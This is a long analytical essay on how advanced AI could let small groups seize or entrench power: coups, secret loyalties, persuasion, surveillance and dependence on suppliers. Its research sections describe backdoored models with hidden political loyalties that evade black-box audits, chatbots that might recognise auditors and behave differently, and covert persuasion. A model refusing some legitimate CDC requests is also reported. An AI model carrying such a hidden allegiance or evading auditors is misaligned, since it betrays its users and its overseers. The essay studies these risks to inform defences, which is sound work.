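In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down a lot. Earlier, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. This is relevant evidence, but outsiders can't easily measure one company's speed-up, and a forecast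 that changed so much in one revision could change again.

For premise 2, the date when developers automate their research matters less than the order of events. If several do so within a few months of each other and keep selling the results, there may still be several suppliers afterward. If one does it first and stops selling, the lag of open-weight models in 2026 would be a poor guide to what follows.

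### Who decides inside a company

Control of a few companies could be spread across many people, if shareholders, directors and employees all had a say, or it could rest with two or three. The American companies differ in who holds formal power, and Anthropic's arrangements became clearer when it filed to go public in October 2026.

According to Fortune's report on the filing, public shareholders have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. They keep this vote even if they give away their wealth, and each has promised to give away 80% of their shares. The vote lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

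This arrangement does divide power. The trustees could act against the founders through the directors they choose, since a board can normally dismiss a chief executive, and no founder holds the 50.1% alone. But the trustees, directors and founders are a small group, and outsiders have no vote that could overrule them. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the protection it offers depends partly on who would have to agree to an amendment.

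OpenAI's history shows why formal rules may not be enough. In November 2023 a non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its compute, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Within five days Altman was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

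The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they lost because they could not run the company without its staff, who preferred him. The employees used their power to help a chief executive against the people meant to oversee him, but another time they might use it against a chief executive who ordered them to do something they thought wrong.

If AI automated the research, employees' threats to resign would have much less force in either case, and more would depend on who could give the AI instructions. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules for who may use their most advanced internal systems and for what, and that a dedicated board oversee this. Such rules would matter most for the few people with the authority to change them. Stix and colleagues also mention that the companies could merge with state projects or come under partial state control. Government officials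 would then have a say over the best AI, and fewer employees would be in a position to refuse them.

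## How a small group could use AI to seize a state

One of the main obstacles to a coup is that people can refuse orders. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes a state, using AI in place of human supporters. The danger depends on how much plotters have needed supporters in the past and whether AI could replace them.

### Why plotters need other people

A general who wants to overthrow the government rarely commands enough troops to beat the rest of the army, but he can still win if the rest of the army thinks he already has. The political scientist Naunihal Singh developed this idea in *Seizing Power*, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are going to do. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this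 first* contrasts this with the views that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. According to War on the Rocks, most officers told Singh that they backed the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

Suppose an officer who joins a coup expects a promotion, worth 1 to him, if it succeeds and a prison sentence, worth −9, if it fails. If he stays loyal, the new rulers will dismiss him if the coup succeeds, which is worth −3, and nothing will change for him if it fails. If he thinks the coup's chance of success is p, joining is worth p − 9(1 − p) to him and staying loyal is worth −3p, so he should join if p is above 9/13, or about 69%. Whatever the officers think of the government, none of them will join and the coup will fail if they all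 give it a 10% chance, but they will all join and it will succeed if they all give it an 80% chance.

Plotters therefore try hard to look as if they are winning. Davidson describes some of their methods in the podcast interview AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They seize a radio station, announce that the old government has fallen, and occupy important buildings to make the claim believable. They may also call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and see whether anybody objects. An officer who dislikes the plan would have to speak first, in front of people who may be part of it. A tenth of an army can defeat a majority that prefers the old government this way, as long as the soldiers in that majority don't realise how many others share their view.

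The same reasoning can keep a government safe. In the model from *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, when a regime survives a coup attempt, officers learn that it is fairly strong. After that they may never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to. This may partly explain why coups are, according to Davidson, very rare in robust democracies. Coup attempts have been common elsewhere. Lawfare reports from Singh's data that between 1950 and 2000 at least one took place in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 76% in North Africa and the Middle East, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia.

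About half of all coup attempts fail. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza argues that this rate mainly reflects how much risk plotters will accept, rather than how strong governments are, because plotters choose when to strike and move as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. The rate has hardly changed even as attempts have become much rarer. If Capozza is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts without changing the share that succeed. A long history without coups would also be less reassuring, because it would show only that potential plotters thought their chances were poor with the means they had.

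A coup can still fail after its leaders take the capital. Davidson told AXRP about a military regime in Ghana that faced so much discontent across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers had the guns, but they needed the rest of the country to keep things running, and people were less and less willing to cooperate.

### Robots that obey one person

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could remove plotters' need for other people's help, even in an established democracy. One way this could happen is through singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person or group.

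A head of state is best placed to use AI to seize power. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so a president would be unlikely to get their help in a coup. But robots that could do everything soldiers do would have whatever loyalties somebody gave them. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current law to program them to follow the commander-in-chief. The president could defend this as ordinary civilian control of the army, and it would look like that until he sent the robots to close the legislature. He also wouldn't have to show that others had joined the coup, because obedient robots would follow his orders without estimating its chances.

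A military commander could do the same if the robots followed the chain of command without checking whether an order was lawful. But a commander has less say than a president over how the army programs its equipment, and other commanders would have good reason to object to robots that answered only to him. A company leader could hardly use singular loyalty against the state, since no army would knowingly buy robots that obeyed the seller.

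A president could stage such a coup only after robots become good enough to replace soldiers, the army puts many of them into service, and someone decides that they will obey the president without exception. Legislators could block that last step by requiring the robots to refuse certain orders, or to act only when several officials agree. They would need to do this while the army still consists mostly of people, because a president who already had the robots could use them against the legislature.

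Mature democracies have also been better at preventing military coups than at stopping their own leaders from seizing power. Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power until none is left, as happened in Venezuela. A leader who tries this today needs many supporters, so he has to justify his actions in ways they can accept. He would need fewer supporters if AI systems replaced the officials who carry out his policies, and robots could then put down any remaining resistance.

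### Loyalty that nobody can see

A secret loyalty is a hidden allegiance built into an AI that appears to serve its users or the law. Company leaders are best placed to create one because they control how their systems are trained. An army might buy robots that pass all its tests and later help the person who built them stage a coup. A head of state or a general could try the same thing, but would need help from people inside a company or a government AI project.

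Today such a plan would require many people to keep quiet. If it takes ten engineers, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody talks is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If AI does nearly all the work and the leader needs only one human helper, that chance rises to 90%. This is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about secret loyalties once AI does most AI research.

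The loyalty must also survive further training and get past auditors. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how easily auditors could find one. They gave each of three versions of an open-weight model, the largest with 32 billion parameters, a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. In some circumstances the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and in no more than one in 40 similar conversations where it was not supposed to.

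Lamerton and Roger then tried auditing the models by questioning them and reading their answers. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never found the loyalty with any of five standard techniques, even when they knew what triggered it. An automated auditing program could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most did much worse. An AI that read samples of the training data was far better at finding signs of tampering.

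Earlier research supports this. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden behaviours can persist through safety training, and that some training meant to remove them can hide them instead. Marks and colleagues had teams of auditors look for hidden objectives in models. Questioning the models directly failed every time under realistic conditions, but examining their internal workings could reveal the objectives. Other researchers detected some hidden behaviours with simple measurements of activity inside the network, though nobody knows whether these measurements would work on a model trained to evade them.

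An auditor who can examine the training data and the model's internals therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a secret loyalty, while a customer who can only talk to the model has very little chance. But the models in these experiments were small, and their loyalty consisted of giving bad advice to individual users. An AI that helped to seize a state would have to recognise the right moment, work with other systems, and hide its loyalty for months or years. Future AI may be able to do all this, but auditors may also have better tools by then.

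### When only one group has the best AI

A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The group might be a company's leaders or the officials running a state project, and a general would need one of them to give him access.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways to use such an advantage. The group could design and build new weapons without employing people who might report it. It could hack into the army's existing robots. It could also use the AI as a political adviser, which would suit a head of state who already has legal authority. Davidson describes executive coups as long struggles in which a leader and his opponents try to outmanoeuvre each other. The leader would be more likely to win if he alone had superhuman advice on constitutional law and public opinion.

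A small group could use AI to seize a state only if one AI project were well ahead of the others and a few people controlled who used its best systems. Neither was clearly true in December 2026, when a president's opponents could get AI advice about as good as his. An intelligence explosion could change this. Wider access to the best models would be the most direct defence, and employees could also expose leaders who kept those models for private use.

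Exclusive access to advanced AI is most dangerous in combination with loyal AI, because advice alone does not give anyone control of an army. A president could ask the AI how to introduce robots loyal to him without alarming the legislature. A company leader could use it to hide AI systems' loyalties from auditors with weaker tools. Secret loyalties could in turn protect a lead, for example if a rival relied on systems that secretly worked against it. An alliance that combined the president's legal authority with the company leader's technology seems more plausible than a company defeating the state by itself.

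### Anthropic against the Department of War

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the U.S. government fought publicly over who sets the limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to carry out offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes as fully autonomous weapons.

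In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

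Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he made the designation formal on 3 March.

The government's argument rests on a sound democratic principle. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* likewise argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A company that could decide which wars a country fights would itself hold dangerously concentrated power. Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation, and that Claude could contain hidden biases or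 backdoors.

But Anthropic did not have that kind of control. Its limits were only terms in a contract, and it could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Michael replied that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone for permission to make an exception to one of its limits, which he saw as a role in operational decisions. Such a call could be a problem in a war, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies.

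On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had imposed the measures without a fair hearing. It also held that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The court noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

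Anthropic lost its challenge, in another court, to a separate designation made under a 2018 law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the finding that the department had "ample support" for its decision. One of the three judges dissented. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit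 Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the department from obtaining AI. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology. Because the department had several suppliers, no single company could dictate to it or restrain it. If a future president wanted robots that obeyed only him, one company's refusal would probably send the contract elsewhere. A refusal would be more effective if all the capable suppliers joined in, or if the limits were written into law. Some staff at OpenAI and Google saw a common interest with Anthropic and filed a brief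 supporting it in the pending court case.

Michael's fear of backdoors is essentially a fear of secret loyalty. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry applies to every supplier. According to the court, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of people and other models. Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed with similar tests.

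### Whether these coups could work

Armies adopt new weapons slowly and can buy them from several companies, so one person may never control enough robots to stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that armies will be cautious, but think that fear of a foreign rival could make them hurry. They also point out that successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of an army's AI systems, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the robots, the leader of any one of them would control twice that share.

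However, the other 90% may intervene. Davidson agrees that a minority would lose if the majority all knew they were on the same side. Officers are afraid to ask each other which side they are on, but robots from different suppliers could compare their orders within seconds, and they might be programmed to defend the legislature. That would make a company leader's coup much harder, but it would require armed machines that could start fighting one another without a human order, which a sensible government might consider too dangerous. It would also do little against a president who had persuaded all five suppliers to make their robots put his commands first.

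A government can also watch a company, raid its offices and cut off its electricity. Officials can move fast once they regard a company as an opponent. In the Anthropic dispute, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. But that was an open quarrel about contract terms, while *AI-Enabled Coups* is concerned with companies that give officials no reason to suspect them until it is too late. Even in 2026 the military gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and a government that relied on one company for its defences might not be able to wait that long. Still, a company leader would have to deceive the staff, the auditors, the army and rival companies at once. A president would begin with legal command of the army, and is therefore the greater danger as long as governments remain stronger than companies.

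AI might also refuse to take part. Developers already train models to turn down some requests, and a robot trained to respect the constitution could be harder to bribe or frighten than a soldier. But the developer or the buyer decides what it will refuse. In 2025 a general commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. That correction was sensible, but someone with worse motives could remove other refusals in a similar way. Davidson's point about current law also applies here, because a robot that refuses only unlawful orders offers little protection if the law tells it to obey the president. A robot can also be misled, since it may have only its commander's description of the "armed rebels" in the square, when soldiers who know the city may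 realise they are students.

Finally, robots need people to repair them, supply their parts and keep the power on, and those people can strike. Suppose each robot needs a human mechanic once a month, with repairs spread evenly. If all the mechanics refused to work, only about a tenth of the robots would be out of action after three days, when the coup might already be over, but all of them would be after a month. Davidson replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation a new regime needs. Those machines would have to run mines, factories and power stations as well as patrol the streets, which is much more than a coup requires. Until they exist, a regime with an army of robots could still lose power as Ghana's did.

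## How a small group could gain control without a coup

A group that seizes the capital needs soldiers and mechanics to keep working for it, but one that gains influence slowly and legally may never have to give an order that anyone would refuse. Rose Hadshar gives this slower route more weight than her colleague Tom Davidson does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she did not really expect Americans to lose the vote, but she fears that it will stop mattering.

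### Rule by a few while elections continue

In an invented scenario in her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how a country might reach a point where parties pick candidates with the help of biased AI, voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide everything else. In the same story, a president fails to block a merger of two AI companies.

In 2029 Apex builds AI that does research as well as people do. Its rivals, some Chinese, are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council makes the main decisions about military AI and income redistribution. Most citizens can use only limited versions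 of the technology. When they ask their AI advisers about the merger, they hear that it serves the national interest. By 2035 the two companies' executives could take over the council openly, but they don't need to because their systems already draft most proposals, compare the options and filter what the other members read.

Few steps in this scenario would look like a seizure of power at the time. The company first becomes more capable than everyone else, then gains a role inside the state. The state comes to rely on the company for money and advice, and finally for its understanding of events.

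Hadshar expects the people who would lose power to fight to keep it, but only if they notice in time. A possible war, mass unemployment and arguments over whether AI deserves rights could all seem more urgent. Outsiders may not know who has the best models or the most compute, or what the big companies have privately agreed. Some people might also accept wealth in return for giving up power. If returns to capital are enormous, anyone who already owns capital will become very rich, and may not mind that their children will have no say in politics.

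This is plausible, but the story depends on a lot of luck. Other nations have stagnated by 2035, with no explanation of how competitors who were a few months behind in 2029 fell so far back. The story also depends on bias that weaker AI cannot detect, which is likely only if one developer has a large lead. Hadshar does not think the slow route requires an intelligence explosion, and she expects control over information would matter more if progress were slower, because such control takes time to turn into power. But slower progress would also give rivals, reporters and prosecutors more time to find out what was happening.

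A group that wanted to gain control without a coup could watch its opponents, change people's minds, or make the government depend on it. Researchers have some evidence about each method.

### Surveillance and repression

The evidence on surveillance comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with a database of almost three million government contracts, about 28,000 of which were between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one of these, a city's police department ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

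When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative district smaller than a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy it where they expect protests, and a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused them. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people protest on a given day, and police cannot control them. In prefectures where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or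 by about half if police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the AI made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

Police departments that bought the AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is modest but direct evidence for premise 1, because the state kept order with fewer new officers.

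The estimates are rather imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter is only weakly significant, though it is more significant after adjusting for differences in population. The purchases were not random, as the weather was, so something else about those prefectures might explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. The Communist Party was already in full control, so the study is evidence about how AI helps a dictatorship keep order, not about how a democracy becomes a dictatorship.

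Still, facial recognition technology is for sale, and companies that won police contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting it. The technology can identify people in a crowd but cannot reveal what they are planning. AI that reads private messages could find a protest's organisers before anyone had left home. Any government with such a system, including a fairly elected one, would have a strong advantage over its opponents.

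### Persuasion

Persuasion is the better tool for a group that wants to keep up the appearance of democracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and the average conversation took nine minutes. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

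The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A small open-weight model did as well as one version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the best of at least 12 possible replies. The owner of the best AI may therefore have no great advantage in persuasion.

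AI has since out-persuaded the most skilled people researchers could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It won by writing long replies almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

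When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, though, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Most of the gain came from people who already sympathised with the cause, and the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. A company might therefore find it easier to mobilise its existing supporters than to win over its critics, which could still make a small faction look like a mass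 movement. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the result may not carry over to strikes or even to voting.

All these participants were taking paid surveys and giving the AI their attention. A company that secretly wanted to change its users' politics would have to do it while they were asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

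| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect at once, while someone in the other group might have last read about basic income weeks before. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as in the 2025 experiments, it would be about 0.14 after a month, still four times as large as the effect of hidden persuasion.

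The hidden chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Users whose habits gave it more chances did not change their minds more than other users. Politics is also rare in ordinary use. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude.

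A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained version, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. In May 2025, news outlets reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball.

One percentage point could still decide a close election. If half of 100 million voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, 500,000 people would switch and the gap between the candidates would change by a million votes. But the one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Velez and colleagues also chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. However, they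 changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could also train it to persuade and keep using it that way for years.

Controlling a public would take much more than winning one election, because a company would have to keep people on its side as the effects of its persuasion wore off and its rivals' chatbots argued against it. Competition might not help much if all the companies wanted the same thing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

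Hadshar is less worried about the average voter than about the people who check the powerful. She thinks that in ten or 20 years journalists and the Supreme Court will have to use AI to get and analyse information, because they will not be able to keep up otherwise. If a judge's AI assistant leaves one important document out of its summary, the ruling may change even if the judge's opinions do not. The persuasion experiments do not cover this danger, because they measure whether AI can move people towards a stated opinion.

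### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors tried a more familiar method in the American midterm elections of November 2026 by giving to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million. They lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the vote, having spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. They won every safe race they entered, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) notes that those candidates would have won anyway.

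These totals combine AI and cryptocurrency money, but reporting on AI groups alone suggests the same conclusion. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the groups backed also lost. Time's Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats, who won control of Congress.

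The AI groups had more to show for their money in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries. That included $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and was running for Congress. He lost, though the money may not have been the reason, and he said it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But other legislators may hesitate to write such a bill.

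The two networks also wanted different things. Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company, while Public First celebrated the November results as a blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. By late October, the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In The Intercept's original report, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) says the groups changed tactics after a backlash in both parties.

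Money can still buy influence over AI policy. A company that backs a losing candidate can lobby the winner, and lobbying gets less attention than an election. Hadshar's profile describes a scenario in which AI studies each member of Congress and offers a tailored mixture of arguments, money and help with re-election. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules, which matter because voters cannot punish donors they do not know about. Even so, spending a quarter of a billion dollars achieved very little in the races where it could have made a difference.

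### Dependence on a few suppliers

A company gains more power over a government that cannot work without it. Such dependence was limited in 2026, when the Department of War could replace Anthropic because other companies sold AI of similar quality.

Hadshar describes what might happen if one AI supplier were far ahead of the others. The government would want to test that supplier's AI for hidden bias, but the only systems good enough to do the testing might come from the same company. Even well-meaning officials could spend years on it and still not know whether the AI they had bought was biased.

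Tax revenue could have a similar effect. Suppose AI companies pay 60% of a government's taxes, and one of them pays half of that. If that company threatens to move abroad, the government could lose 30% of its tax revenue, which ministers may fear more than a hostile advertising campaign. The company might be bluffing, since it would have to find another country with enough electricity and chips, but ministers who have to pay pensions next month may not want to take the risk.

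### When influence becomes control

Companies have always lobbied, made donations and threatened to move their factories. Hadshar admits it may be hard to tell normal corruption from the moment when everybody else is about to lose power permanently. A useful sign is whether a company can still lose on an issue it cares about and has to accept the result.

AI companies still faced outside checks on their power in 2026. In November, local voters in 10 states decided 41 measures about data centres, most of which would restrict building, and sided against the data centres nearly every time, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their claim that the company presented ChatGPT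 as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. Whatever the courts decide, state lawyers can use a lawsuit to demand internal documents, which a company beyond any check could refuse to hand over.

These defeats count against the idea that AI companies already control American politics. But a company blocked in one county can build in another. Voters were also dealing with things they could see, such as electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The public in Hadshar's scenario has power over visible matters too, and uses it to get better handouts, but it loses control over things few people follow, such as which AI the army buys and what the developers train it to do. A better test would be whether legislators could force a company to change how it trains its models, and then verify the change without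 relying on the company's own AI.

Voters can also still threaten to strike. They may look powerful until machines do their work and a government realizes it can cancel an election without a strike doing much harm.

### Whether AI also strengthens the checks

AI could also help the other side. If persuasion becomes cheap, a village that opposes a data centre can match the arguments in a company's campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. AI might also leave citizens better informed, because it persuades by giving them a lot of information, but only if that information is true. In the experiments with expert persuaders, people were almost completely unable to tell when a larger share of the claims was false.

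Hadshar expects AI to make it much easier to check facts and make sense of events, and she thinks most people will understand the world better with it than without it. But she worries about the gap between them and the most powerful. A newspaper might have a good AI assistant, while a large company has a better one and private data for it to work on. The newspaper may not need to match this, because hiding a pattern in thousands of documents takes a lot of work, and a reporter has to find only one document that reveals it.

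Hidden persuasion by a chatbot is also easier to catch than a private conversation between people, because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers have become more political. This would work against a company that slants its chatbot's answers for everyone, but less well if the chatbot recognised the auditors or behaved differently only with judges and members of Congress.

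The study of Chinese policing is itself an example of people using AI to watch a government. Beraja and colleagues relied on software that finds reports of unrest in the world's news, and they trained a neural network to sort the surveillance companies' products. But they also needed the contracts, which they had only because China's finance ministry keeps a public record of what the police buy.

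## Whether such control would last, and how bad it would be

Most dictators have had more to fear from their own colleagues than from reporters or voters. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. Insiders such as ministers and generals removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

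Premise 4 is that a small group with advanced AI could make its rule last. To test this, we need to know how long dictatorships last without AI and which causes of their collapse AI could remove.

### How long dictatorships last

Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to replace him, because no court will make him keep his promises. If he takes more power than they agreed to and they hesitate to act, their next threat is weaker. A dictator who gets away with this several times becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer remove him. His rule ends in some other way, as when Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

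Few dictators rule for 20 years, but those who do tend to stay in power. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. Revolts removed 24% and coups 10%. Those who were also at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands ruled for 36 years on average, and half of them died in office.

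A regime can outlast its leader. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, counting a regime as the same one while the same basic rules determine who can lead and who has influence. The data cover 4,587 years of autocratic rule, or about 16 years per regime, though some regimes began before the period or continued after it. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another dictatorship. When Iranians overthrew the shah in 1979, for example, clerics took his place.

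A small group could therefore rule a country for decades without help from AI. AI would matter more if it allowed many more dictators to become established, or if it removed whatever eventually ends even an established dictator's rule.

### Death and succession

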